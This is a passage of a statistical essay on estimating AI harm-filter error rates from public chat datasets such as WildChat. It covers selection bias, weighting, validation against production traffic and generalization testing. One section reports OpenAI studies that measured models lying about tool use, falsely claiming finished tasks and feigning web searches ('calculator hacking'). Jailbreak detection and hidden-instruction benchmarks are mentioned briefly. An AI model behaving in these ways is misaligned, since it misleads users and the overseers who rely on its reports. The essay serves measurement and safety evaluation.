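*n* = *f* / ((1 − *f*)ρ²)

Suppose a product handles a billion harmless conversations and its users publish a million of them. Then *f* is 0.001, and if ρ is also 0.001, *n* is about 1,000, so the million published conversations give an estimate about as accurate as 1,000 randomly chosen ones would.

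Here, even a correlation of 0.001 means that users noticeably preferred to publish wrongly flagged conversations. If the true false-positive rate is 0.39 percent, they published about 1 in 660 of those conversations and 1 in 1,000 of the others. That is plausible, since people like to complain about a chatbot that refused a harmless request. The dataset would then show a false-positive rate of 0.59 percent. The usual 95 percent interval, which ignores selection, would extend only 0.015 percentage points either side of that figure and miss the true rate by a wide margin.

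If users published another million conversations with the same preference, the dataset would still show 0.59 percent. The correlation would rise as the dataset grew, and the effective sample size would stay at about 1,000. Meng warns, "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Using a large survey from the 2016 US presidential election, he estimated ρ at about −0.005 for people saying they would vote for Donald Trump. At that value, answers from 2.3 million people, 1 percent of eligible voters, would measure Trump's support about as accurately as 400 answers from a random sample.

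Meng also derives a version of the formula for weighted data. Ideally, weights bring ρ closer to zero, but unequal weights also increase the middle term. With the weights from the first example and a dataset that is a small part of the traffic, weighting reduces the error only if it cuts the size of ρ by more than 22 percent. Weights based on a characteristic unrelated to the filter's errors can therefore make the estimate worse.

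The formula doesn't offer a way to correct the error, because ρ is normally unknown. Every conversation in the dataset has an *R* of 1, so the dataset can't directly show how *R* relates to other variables. ρ also depends on the filter being tested. A dataset with too much role-play would have a substantial ρ for a filter that makes mistakes on role-play, but perhaps a ρ near zero for a filter that makes mistakes on computer code. It can change when a company updates its filter, even if the dataset and the traffic stay the same. A tester can still try several plausible values and see whether the conclusion holds. Meng suggests taking these values from similar studies where the correct answer later became known.

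### Vaccine surveys that weighting did not fix

In 2021, several organizations surveyed Americans about COVID-19 vaccination while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses given. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) used the CDC's counts to measure the error in weighted surveys. This table shows the errors in the estimated share of adults who had received a first dose by mid-May.

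| Survey | Typical size | Characteristics used in weighting | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Age, gender, state and other attributes of Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per round | Age, sex, state, education, race or ethnicity, household size | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 per round | Age, gender, education, race, region, city or country, income and, in some rounds, political party | 4.2 points |

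Both large surveys overestimated vaccination by far more than their margins of error. In April, the Delphi-Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than 10 people. The Axios-Ipsos poll's 95 percent intervals contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

Part of Delphi-Facebook's error came from weights that left out education and race. People without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, were still underrepresented by nearly 20 points after weighting. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the Household Pulse weighted on both. In late March, only 14 percent of its respondents had no education beyond high school, compared with 39 percent of adults. The weights corrected this exactly, yet the survey still overestimated vaccination by 14 points in May. The likely reason is that the second condition failed: among people with the same education,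 age and race, those who answered were more likely to be vaccinated than those who didn't.

Bradley and colleagues suggest that political party and living in a rural area may explain some of the remaining error. Neither large survey included a question about party or weighted on location within a state. The small survey, Axios-Ipsos, recruited people by mail and gave tablets and internet access to those who had none. To separate the effect of recruitment from that of weighting, the researchers reweighted one March round of Axios-Ipsos using only age and gender, much as Delphi-Facebook was weighted. The reweighted round overestimated vaccination by 2 points, compared with 11 for Delphi-Facebook at about the same time, so recruitment evidently mattered more than the choice of weights.

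Small samples can also be inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two also missed the CDC's figure. The CDC's count had errors too, but the researchers found that even a 10 percent error would not change their conclusions about the large surveys.

Topic and language are easy to record, and a company may publish totals for them, so they can be used for weighting much as age and education are in a poll. A user's wish to test the chatbot's limits is harder to weight by, like political party in a poll. It probably affects both who uses a free demo and how often the filter makes mistakes on their messages, but no company publishes how much of its traffic comes from such users. If that wish varies among people who write about the same topic, weighting by topic will remove only part of the bias.

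The vaccine surveys give mixed support for relying on a biased dataset only for comparisons, as people sometimes do. In March, the large surveys' rankings of the states barely agreed with the CDC's, with rank correlations of 0.31 for Delphi-Facebook and 0.26 for the Household Pulse. By May the correlations had risen to 0.78 and 0.74, although the surveys' overall errors had grown. Both surveys also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. A weighted dataset might therefore rank several filters correctly and still give a wrong estimate of how much a filter had improved since the last version.

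AP-NORC began weighting its COVID-19 surveys so that their vaccination rate matched the CDC's. A tester could similarly weight flagged and unflagged conversations to match a company's published flag rate. The weighted flag rate would then be correct, but the false-positive rate might not be. If half of the demo's flags are mistakes and a quarter of the product's are, the weighted false-positive rate will be about twice the true one.

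## Checking a substitute dataset against real traffic

Even a carefully weighted public dataset may produce wrong results for a particular product. A company can check by taking the same measurement on the dataset and on its own logs. Anthropic has published figures that allow this comparison for its harm filters, and OpenAI has made a similar comparison for its models' behavior. Both used WildChat as the substitute.

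### Making the same measurement twice

The tester first keeps constant everything except the conversations that could change the result: the version of the filter, its threshold, the harm policy, the unit of counting, and the person or model that assigns the labels. The tester then runs the filter on random samples of the substitute and of deployed traffic, and divides the rate on traffic by the rate on the substitute. A ratio of 1 means the substitute gives the right rate for this filter and this product. The tester should decide beforehand how far from 1 is acceptable, because a bad ratio is easy to excuse afterwards.

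The comparison needs to cover each category as well as the total, because the totals can match by chance. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 60 role-play and 40 security conversations in the substitute, but 10 and 90 in an equally large sample of traffic. The ratio of wrong flags in traffic to those in the substitute is 1 overall, but 0.17 for role-play and 2.25 for security. If the mix of topics in the traffic changes, the totals will no longer match.

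The ratios are less precise for categories with fewer flags. If one sample has *a* flags and the other has *b*, dividing and multiplying the ratio by e^(1.96√(1/*a* + 1/*b*)) gives the ends of a rough 95 percent interval. For 100 flags on the substitute and 38 in an equally large sample of traffic, the ratio is 0.38 and the interval runs from 0.26 to 0.55. For 10 flags and 4, the ratio is similar, but the interval runs from 0.13 to 1.3. That range includes 1, so the tester couldn't rule out that the two flag rates are equal.

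### One setting on WildChat, different rates on Claude

Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their first two systems so that each refused 0.1 percent of WildChat. They also report how often each system refused requests in production.

| System | Refusal rate on WildChat | Refusal rate in production | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier input and output filters | 0.1% | 0.073% | 0.73 |
| Exchange filter | 0.1% | 0.038% | 0.38 |
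| Two-stage cascade | At most 0.1% | 0.036% | At least 0.36 |
| Final system | Not given | 0.050% | Unknown |

The cascade's WildChat rate is an upper limit because the researchers set the second stage to flag 0.1 percent when used alone, and in the cascade that stage sees only what the first stage passes on.

The refusal rate on WildChat was 1.4 times the production rate for the earlier filters and 2.6 times the production rate for the exchange filter. If Anthropic had corrected the exchange filter's WildChat rate using the ratio from the earlier filters, it would have predicted a production rate of 0.073 percent, almost twice the actual rate. A correction factor from one filter therefore can't be assumed to hold for the next, even when the same company builds both and tunes them on the same dataset.

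The two filters may make mistakes on different conversations. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the exchange filter may react differently to them than to Claude's. But the traffic probably differed too, since each production rate comes from the first week after that system's release. Running both filters on the same week of traffic would separate these explanations. Chance could also matter if the calibration sample was small. In a sample of 10,000 WildChat conversations, a rate of 0.1 percent means 10 flags, which is compatible with a true rate from 0.05 to 0.18 percent.

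The units may also differ. The paper defines the final system's production rate as the share of queries refused. If the WildChat rate is a share of whole conversations, which often contain several queries, WildChat would look worse than it is.

### Why these are not ratios of false-positive rates

One caption in the paper calls the WildChat figure a "false positive rate", but some of the flagged conversations may be harmful. This affects the comparison between filters. The next example uses invented counts per 100,000 conversations. WildChat contains ten times as many harmful conversations as the real traffic, and each filter has the same recall and nearly the same false-positive rate on both.

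| | Correct flags, WildChat | False flags, WildChat | Correct flags, traffic | False flags, traffic | Ratio of flag rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 20 | 80 | 2 | 80 | 0.82 |
| Filter B | 60 | 40 | 6 | 40 | 0.46 |

WildChat gives the right false-positive rate for both filters, but the ratios of flag rates make it look inaccurate for both, and more so for B. Filter B is better at finding harm, so correct flags make up more of its 0.1 percent flag rate. This could explain part of the difference between Anthropic's two systems. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because that would require at least 60 in 100,000 WildChat conversations to be real requests for help with weapons, and most of the dataset's toxic messages are sexual.

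People could estimate how many of a filter's flags are mistakes by reading a random sample of the flagged conversations. A filter that flags 0.1 percent of WildChat's million conversations produces about 1,000 flags. If people read 200 of those and found that half were mistakes, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points. Only Anthropic could do the same for the flags on its own traffic.

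For the final system, Cunningham and colleagues ran the filter silently on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. It scored requests without blocking any, and flagged 0.05 percent of them. Silent running keeps users' reactions out of the count. When a filter really blocks, someone with a harmless question may reword it five times and add five refusals, or give up and add only one. But attackers don't react to a silent filter either, so the month says little about what they would send once it started blocking. (The caption to the production figures says that they all come from the first week after deployment, which doesn't fit a month of silent running, so the final system's rate may not be strictly comparable with the others.)

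A comparison between two filters is also misleading if the measurement changes. Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05 percent as an 87 percent drop from the original system's 0.38 percent. The 0.38 percent, reported in *Constitutional Classifiers*, was the increase in refusals on 5,000 conversations, using a filter whose policy covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic said in its earlier announcement that this increase was not statistically significant. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design with a policy covering all four kinds of weapon, it refused 0.073 percent of production traffic, and the drop from that figure to 0.05 percent is 32 percent.

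### OpenAI's test of WildChat

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, made a much broader comparison at OpenAI, but they measured how often models gave bad answers rather than how often a filter made mistakes. They took about 100,000 random WildChat conversations, removed the final answer from each, and had five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, write a new one. A judge based on GPT-5 Thinking checked the answers for 11 types of disallowed content, such as hate or advice on self-harm, and eight types of misaligned behavior, such as inventing facts or lying about the use of a tool. They compared the rates with estimates from about 200,000 or more production conversations per model.

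They found that 95 percent of the WildChat predictions were within a factor of 11 of the production rate (1.04 orders of magnitude) in either direction. They call the predictions "surprisingly accurate", which is fair given that the conversations were two to three years old. But a factor of 11 is too wide for most decisions about a filter. If a test predicted a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the production rate could be as low as 0.01 percent or as high as 1.1 percent, and a company would act very differently at each.

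The correlation between the predicted and actual rates was 0.65. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it may seem, because the rates span four orders of magnitude, and a substitute that only separates common problems from very rare ones will produce a sizeable correlation. In this invented example, every prediction is wrong by a factor of five.

| Problem | Rate in traffic, per million answers | Rate on the substitute, per million answers |
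|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 |
| B | 10 | 2 |
| C | 100 | 500 |
| D | 1,000 | 200 |
| E | 10,000 | 50,000 |

The correlation between the logarithms of these rates is 0.90, because errors of a factor of five are small compared with the 10,000-fold range. OpenAI's lower correlation of 0.65 allows larger errors, since the WildChat rates account for only 0.65², or 42 percent, of the variance in the production rates. Assuming the production rates have a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, the remaining scatter is 0.7 × √(1 − 0.42), or 0.53. About 95 percent of the rates would then lie within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the fitted line, which matches the spread of errors that Sheahan and Carroll report.

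A tester comparing models needs to know whether the substitute ranks them correctly on the same problem. Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models within each category, once by production rate and once by WildChat rate. The average rank correlation over 18 categories was 0.57, far more than chance would produce. Differences between common and rare problems can't inflate this figure, so it is better evidence than the 0.65. But WildChat still put many pairs of models in the wrong order. In a related analysis of three of the models, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that WildChat picked the better of two models 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

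Some of the error comes from chance rather than from how WildChat was collected. In production, 3.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 answers were unsafe answers about self-harm. Even a perfect substitute with 100,000 conversations would contain only about four such cases on average, and could easily contain one or eight. A larger sample would reduce this part of the error, and it is easy to draw one from a public dataset of a million conversations.

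### Tools and long tasks

Sheahan and Carroll connect six categories with agentic work, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. They report that WildChat's errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others, but a few enormous misses probably dominate that average. The six categories account for about 30 of the 95 predictions, and only about five of the 95 missed by more than a factor of 11, so the figure can't describe a typical agentic prediction. It is better read as a sign that WildChat occasionally fails very badly on agentic behavior.

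Sheahan and Carroll suggest that the cause is WildChat's short conversations, which involve no tools or long tasks. About 67 percent of the conversations in their sample had at most two user messages, and 3 percent contained only a greeting. Their explanation is plausible, but the simulation may also be partly responsible, because OpenAI had similar difficulties with tools when it used its own recent traffic instead of WildChat.

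### Replaying recent traffic

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the researchers sampled user messages from conversations with one model, kept each conversation up to that message, and had the next model write the reply. They then froze the judge's instructions, recorded the rate of each problem as a forecast, and repeated the measurement on real traffic after the new model's release. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 came from a version of the procedure that they improved after that model's release but before they looked at the results.

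Across three models, forecasts from recent traffic were wrong by an average factor of 1.75, compared with 2.44 for forecasts from WildChat. Since much of this error remains even when the conversations come from the right product, only part of the 2.44 is due to WildChat itself. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a public summary of the work, reports a median error of 1.5 for the replayed traffic and worst errors that can be roughly 10 times larger.

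The researchers also compared the replay with a set of hard prompts, conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. They looked at 13 cases in which the rate of one kind of disallowed content in production had changed by at least half from one model to the next. The replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases (92 percent), and the hard prompts did so in 7 (54 percent).

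Three of the hard prompts' six failures were on extremism, where every model had a perfect score on them, so they predicted no change. Without extremism, the replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7 of 10. When small changes are included, the totals are 20 of 27 for the replay and 16 of 27 for the hard prompts. The replay is probably better at predicting the direction of change, but much of the headline gap comes from one category that had become too easy.

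The replay did less well against the assumption that rates would not change. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than the previous model's rate in 11 of 20 categories, but not more accurate on average. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half, the replay was more accurate in 8. This comparison favors the replay, because assuming no change is bound to do badly on categories chosen for having changed. Nobody knows in advance which categories those will be.

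The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. The previous model's rate, 11.0, would have been a better forecast.

To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment, so any remaining gap had to come from the simulation rather than the choice of conversations. Most of the largest errors remained, including this one. With a perfect simulation, the worst error in any category would have been about a factor of 2.5. The researchers suspect that they generated answers with different software from that used in production, and say they have since fixed this.

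A company can run the same check on a harm filter by putting last week's conversations through the test copy of the filter and comparing the results with the logged decisions. If they disagree, the fault is in the test setup. For example, the test copy may receive shortened conversations or text with the names masked. It makes sense to run this check before blaming a public dataset for a mismatch.

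The production rates also change over time. In many categories, the rate varied more from week to week under the same model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also changing its system prompts during those weeks. A ratio based on a single week of traffic may therefore be out of date a month later. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat's mix changes too, with the share of conversations asking the chatbot to generate text rising from 23 to 55 percent between spring 2023 and late summer 2024. A threshold tuned on the early part of WildChat might refuse a different share of the later part.

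### Whose conversations count as real traffic

OpenAI's replay and the production rates it used as the correct answers both left out several kinds of conversation:

- conversations of users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models
- Temporary Chats, which don't appear in a user's history
- traffic from OpenAI's employees
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations
- requests that reach the models through other companies' software
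- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- any conversation with an attached file

The study also covered only the Thinking versions of the models. The results therefore describe people who use these models in ordinary ChatGPT without attaching files, and who haven't opted out of sharing their data. Because the researchers sampled messages rather than people, heavy users have more influence on the results.

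The check can't reveal errors caused by these exclusions, because the same conversations are missing from both datasets. Suppose a fifth of conversations have attached files and are excluded, and a problem occurs in 30 of every 100,000 answers in those conversations but only 10 of every 100,000 elsewhere. The true overall rate is 14 per 100,000. A forecast of 10 would match the measured production rate exactly but be too low for the product as a whole.

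A sample that excludes Temporary Chats and conversations with long attached files may miss the conversations that matter most for a harm filter, because people with something to hide may prefer a Temporary Chat and a long file can conceal a harmful request. A company that validates WildChat against such a sample can claim only that WildChat resembles the rest of the traffic.

OpenAI tested the method separately on agentic work, using about 120,000 Codex sessions. Another model simulated the tools so that the unreleased model couldn't damage live systems. When the simulator had enough information about the original session, a model asked to pick out the real session did no better than chance. But the sessions came from OpenAI's own staff, who are unlikely to resemble its customers.

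### What outside testers gain

Sheahan and Carroll argue that public conversations let governments and independent researchers test models realistically without access to private logs. Outsiders don't know the previous model's production rates either, so they can't estimate a new model's rates by assuming nothing has changed. An estimate that is typically wrong by a factor of two or three is much better than not knowing whether a problem affects one answer in 100 or one in 100,000.

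Outsiders also can't see a model's full private reasoning, which the judge used to detect some kinds of misalignment. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error on WildChat only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, although the predictions for concealed uncertainty became about three times worse. This limitation matters less for harm filters because most of them work from the visible conversation.

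A public dataset also allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking whether each answer was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented scenarios. For those eleven, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. That could mean ordinary conversations reveal a model's general safety, or that Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary failures. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which. Neither ranking was checked against the other companies' traffic, so the correlation doesn't show that WildChat predicts what those companies' users see.

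Using the same judge for WildChat and production keeps the measurement constant, but the judge's mistakes can make the two look more alike than they are. Suppose a problem occurs in 2 of every 100,000 answers on WildChat and 10 in production, and the judge wrongly flags another 10 in each. The measured rates are 12 and 20, so WildChat seems to underestimate the production rate by a factor of 1.7 when the true factor is 5. The effect is largest for rare problems. Sheahan and Carroll also warn that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models. The ranking of the 15 models hardly changed when they repeated it with a judge based on o3, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. A better test would use people, or another company's model, to relabel a random sample of answers from both WildChat and production.

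It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond ChatGPT. WildChat's users were talking to older OpenAI models, and the OpenAI researchers acknowledge that the dataset may predict OpenAI's models better than other companies'. Hicke and Tomlinson also found different usage on Microsoft's Copilot, where looking up simple facts made up 62 percent of tasks at the start of their study period, compared with 32 percent at the start of WildChat. They didn't measure harmful answers or filter errors, so their comparison doesn't show how much this difference would matter for a filter on Copilot.

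Only the developers can supply the missing evidence. Sheahan and Carroll want AI companies to validate open datasets against their private traffic, and a company could do this for a harm filter without releasing any conversations. For each category, it would publish the number of conversations checked, the flag rate and the share of flags that were mistakes, both on WildChat and on its own traffic. An outsider could then calculate how far the filter's false-positive rate on WildChat differs from its rate on the company's traffic. To measure recall, the company would also have to label unflagged conversations from both sources. It would have to repeat the comparison for each new filter, since Anthropic's ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.38 from one design to the next.

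## What a test result allows one to claim about generalization

When a company says that its harm filter generalizes, it could mean that the filter works on new cases from the same source, on another dataset, on a particular product's traffic, or on later traffic or traffic from people trying to beat it. Each claim needs its own evidence. The figures in the last column are invented.

| The filter works on | Evidence for this | Not enough | A sentence the company could honestly write |
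|---|---|---|---|
| New cases from the same source | A random part of the dataset, kept out of training and out of the choice of threshold | The score on the training data | "On 2,000 unused prompts from our training source, the filter caught 95 percent of the harmful ones." |
| Another dataset | A whole dataset from a different source, kept out of training | A random split of several pooled datasets | "On a dataset from a source we did not train on, it caught 81 percent." |
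| A named product's traffic | A labelled random sample of that traffic, or a substitute checked against it | Public benchmarks alone, however many | "In September it wrongly flagged about 0.3 percent of harmless conversations in our app, not counting users who opted out of review." |
| Later or hostile traffic | Repeated samples over time, and attacks by people who know the filter | One sample of past traffic | "Recall was 78 to 85 percent in monthly samples from January to June. Twenty red-teamers found two ways past the filter in 500 hours." |

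Even a claim about new cases from the same source goes beyond the dataset. NIST points out that two language models can differ significantly on a benchmark's questions but not on the wider set of questions like them. The same could happen with two filters.

### Holding out a whole dataset

A random split is a weak test of whether a filter will work on other data, because the filter may learn to tell the sources of the prompts apart instead of detecting harm. Suppose all the harmful prompts come from a jailbreak collection and all the harmless ones are office emails. A filter that flags everything except emails would get a perfect score on a random split.

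Leave-one-dataset-out testing is designed to catch this. With ten datasets, the tester trains ten versions of the filter, each on nine of the datasets, and scores each version on the one left out. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) did this with 18 public datasets, two of them merged, containing about 105,000 prompts. The filters were simple classifiers that took a language model's internal activity as input. The area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, was 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 with whole datasets held out.

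Part of this drop could be an artifact, because the 0.912 combines scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, and those scores may not be on the same scale. The results for single datasets avoid this problem. On a set of harmless emails from the energy company Enron, the false-positive rate was 0.8 percent when the classifier had trained on other Enron emails and 17.4 percent when it hadn't. On another dataset, called safeguard, accuracy fell by only about one point. (The two figures for each dataset come from different samples of it.)

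Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, found a similar drop for safety routers, which choose one of several language models to answer a request. They predicted from a request's text whether a given model would answer harmfully. The area under the curve was 0.856 with random splits and 0.651 with whole categories of harm held out. This is indirect evidence about input filters, which also judge requests by their text. A router predicts how a particular model will behave, whereas a filter has to judge whether the request itself is harmful, which it can be even if every model refuses it.

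When researchers in the same study used the test requests to pick the safer of two models, its rate of harmful answers was lower than that of a model picked on training data. The difference averaged 0.3 percentage points with random splits and 4.5 points with held-out categories. A company that tries several filters or thresholds on a held-out dataset and reports the best result is likely to overstate the filter's performance in the same way.

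In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) used leave-one-dataset-out testing for a different purpose. They built "correctness models", which predict whether a filter's decision was right, for use on conversations that staff may not read. They developed each model on 12 labelled public datasets, tested it on a thirteenth, and repeated this until every dataset had been held out once.

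| Filter | Filter's accuracy | Accuracy of the best correctness model | Held-out datasets on which it beat trusting every decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% | 11 of 13 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% | 6 of 13 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | 83% | 9 of 13 |

A correctness model that assumes the filter is always right would get the score in the second column. For Qwen3Guard, the best correctness model improved on that score by 11 points on average, but it didn't help on most of the 13 datasets. A company that hasn't read its traffic can't tell which of these datasets its traffic resembles, so the average is a poor guide to the improvement it would get.

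This design tests how well the correctness models generalize, not how well the filters do. The filters came ready-made, and their developers may have trained them on some of the same datasets. The correctness models are also unsuitable for estimating a filter's accuracy on unread traffic. Among those that gave probabilities, even the best had an average gap of about 20 points between its confidence and how often the filter was right. Faulkner and colleagues recommend using the models mainly to decide which of a filter's decisions need a second check.

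### When every dataset leaves out the same thing

The 13 datasets in *CorrectGuard* may have limited variety. Two appear to be versions of the same benchmark, BIPIA, which tests for malicious instructions hidden in documents, so when one is held out, the training data still includes a similar dataset. Only one of the 13 consists entirely of harmless prompts, and none is a sample of a product's traffic.

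Adding datasets reduces some errors but not others. The score on dataset *k* can be written as

score = true rate in traffic + *b* + *e*ₖ

where *b* is an error that all the datasets share and *e*ₖ is specific to one of them. Averaging over many datasets makes the specific errors tend to cancel, but leaves *b* unchanged. Nor does *b* make the scores disagree, since it is the same in all of them.

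Suppose a filter catches 95 percent of harmful requests in short messages and 40 percent in long files. Eight benchmarks of short messages would all give a recall of about 95 percent, but in a product where half of the harmful requests are in long files, recall would be 67.5 percent. Gaps shared across benchmarks may also help explain why several filters that did well on public prompts did badly on Young's newly written ones.

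Fomin acknowledges that leave-one-dataset-out testing understates how much a filter's performance drops in deployment when the datasets were made in similar ways. Before counting datasets, a tester should list the main features of the product's traffic, such as attached files, long conversations and languages, and check that at least one dataset covers each.

### Later traffic and hostile traffic

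A filter can get worse over time even if nobody changes it. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks and harmless prompts from 2023, then tested it on later prompts. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 percent over nine months. Retraining the detector every week on its own decisions, with no new human labels, kept the overall miss rate at 0.3 percent, compared with 4 percent without retraining.

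The 0.2 percent may be too low, because the harmless prompts came from WildChat and the jailbreaks from other collections, so the detector could have learned to tell the sources apart. The rise from that figure is more informative than the figure itself. But the study assumes that attackers don't design jailbreaks to beat the detector, so it is evidence about later traffic, not about people trying to get past a particular filter.

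Ordinary prompts change too. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) presents a framework called LENS and applies it to English prompts from WildChat. Seegmiller and Preum trained 81 language models, three on each of 27 sets of prompts, and created 192 settings in which the training and test prompts came from different periods, user groups or regions. In each setting, they compared a model with an otherwise identical one whose training prompts matched the test prompts, using GPT-4o to judge which gave the better answer.

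| Difference between training and test prompts | Settings | Lost to the twin | Beat the twin | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 64 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 72 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The paper's "73% average loss" is the average share of comparisons that the mismatched models lost. It doesn't mean their quality fell by 73 percent, since a model can give a good answer and still lose to a slightly better one. For differences in time period, the two models were fairly evenly matched, partly because both had trained on prompts from the early months.

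The results for user group and region are surprisingly lopsided. The researchers removed identical prompts, but they don't report confining each person's prompts to either the twin's training data or the test. Some heavy users sent many variations of one template, so the twin may have trained on near-copies of the test prompts.

LENS tested language models, not filters, and used a version of WildChat without its toxic conversations, so it provides no evidence about a filter's recall. Its direct comparison of the prompts is more relevant. On a similarity scale where random samples of WildChat scored 0.96, prompts from different periods scored 0.54 on average and prompts from different regions scored about 0.05. A filter's false-positive rate in one region could therefore fail to predict its rate in another, but confirming this would require measuring both.

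An operator can watch for changes by comparing the filter's recent scores with older ones. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested such an alarm, which detected 87 percent of the study's constructed shifts. On varied production traffic, false alarms became 5.4 times as common unless the alarm was recalibrated on representative traffic. A change in scores does not necessarily mean that accuracy has fallen. The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that recall has not fallen. If one message in 1,000 is harmful and attackers learn to disguise half of those, the scores of only one message in 2,000 will change.

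### Bounds for traffic that nobody sampled

A company with no data on part of its traffic can still put limits on the overall error rate. Let *m* be the unsampled share of harmless traffic, *p* the false-positive rate in the rest, and *q* the unknown rate in the unsampled part. Then

overall rate = (1 − *m*)*p* + *mq*

and *q* must be between 0 and 100 percent. If *m* is 25 percent and *p* is 0.39 percent, the weighted rate from the earlier demo example, the overall rate is between about 0.29 and 25.3 percent. The range is always as wide as the unsampled share, so labelling more of the sampled traffic can't narrow it. Information about the missing part can.

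| What the company knows or assumes about the unsampled quarter | Overall false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.29% to 25.3% |
| The filter flags 1.2 percent of it | 0.29% to about 0.6% |
| Its rate is between those of the best and worst groups in the demo (0.1 and 2.0 percent) | 0.32% to 0.79% |
| Its rate is the same as in the rest | 0.39% |

The flag rate is the most useful of these because it limits *q* to about 1.2 percent when harm is rare, even if the missing conversations are nothing like the others. Outsiders usually can't see the flag rate, though.

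Without the flag rate, one has to rely on an assumption. Using the best and worst groups as limits would be defensible if the missing quarter consisted of business customers who do much the same work as everyone else, but not if it consisted of security firms, because the filter might flag a large share of their requests.

A tester can also work backwards from the claim. The overall rate exceeds 1 percent only if *q* exceeds (1 − 0.2925)/0.25, or about 2.8 percent. People who know the missing customers may be able to judge whether that is likely, even if they can't estimate *q*.

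Recall is harder to bound because the untested quarter of the traffic could contain far more than a quarter of the harmful conversations. If it contains half of them, and the filter catches 60 percent of those in the rest of the traffic, overall recall is between 30 and 80 percent. If that share is unknown, recall could be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

*A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) offers a tighter limit on the effects of selection bias for datasets that contain every kind of case but in the wrong proportions. Like ordinary weighting, the method assumes that entry into the dataset is unrelated to anything else about a case once every characteristic that affects selection is held fixed. The tester also needs full data from the target population on at least one of those characteristics, and the population's mean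 and variance for the others.

The method weights the dataset to match the target on the fully observed characteristics, then assumes the worst case for the others to set an upper bound on the error. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless role-play from people testing its limits and 1 percent of other harmless role-play. In the simplest case, the bound would use 3 percent for all harmless role-play. When the researchers simulated biased selection from a US health database, the true error was within the bound in 97 percent of prediction tasks, compared with 82 percent for the next best method. The bound can fail when samples are small or selection is extreme.

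To use this method for a filter, a tester would need to know how common limit-testing is in the product's traffic, and that figure is unpublished. The method also can't help with the quarter that the dataset omits.

### Auditing "F1 of 0.95 across eight benchmarks"

Suppose a company's model card, which describes a model and its test results, reports an F1 score of 0.95 for a filter. If half of the test prompts are harmful, F1 equals 2*r*/(1 + *r* + *f*), where *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate. The score could therefore mean a recall of 90.5 percent with almost no false positives, or perfect recall with a false-positive rate of 10.5 percent, so a reader should ask for both rates.

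| Fact | Company's answer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Researchers or language models wrote all the prompts | The score is not a measurement of the product's traffic |
| Dates | 2022 to 2024 | Newer jailbreaks are missing |
| Inclusion rules | Single English messages, with harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones | Files, long conversations and most ordinary requests are missing |
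| Prevalence | Half of the prompts are harmful | Precision will probably be much lower in use |
| Sampling probabilities | Unknown, because the makers chose prompts by hand | Any weighting depends on assumptions about how prompts got in |
| Labelling | People labelled three sets, and the other five use the instruction that generated each prompt | Some apparent errors in the five may be correct decisions |
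| Overlap with training data | The filter trained on other prompts from those five sets | Only three sets test it on a new source |
| Threshold and averaging | The company chose one threshold on the five sets, then averaged the eight F1 scores | The three new sets played no part in choosing the threshold |

The company then reports the results separately, with an average F1 of 0.99 on the five familiar sets and 0.88 on the three new ones. The average over all eight is (5 × 0.99 + 3 × 0.88)/8, or 0.95. Most of the headline score comes from sources the filter had already seen.

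| New set | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 470 of 500 | 15 of 500 | 0.95 |
| B | 430 of 500 | 30 of 500 | 0.90 |
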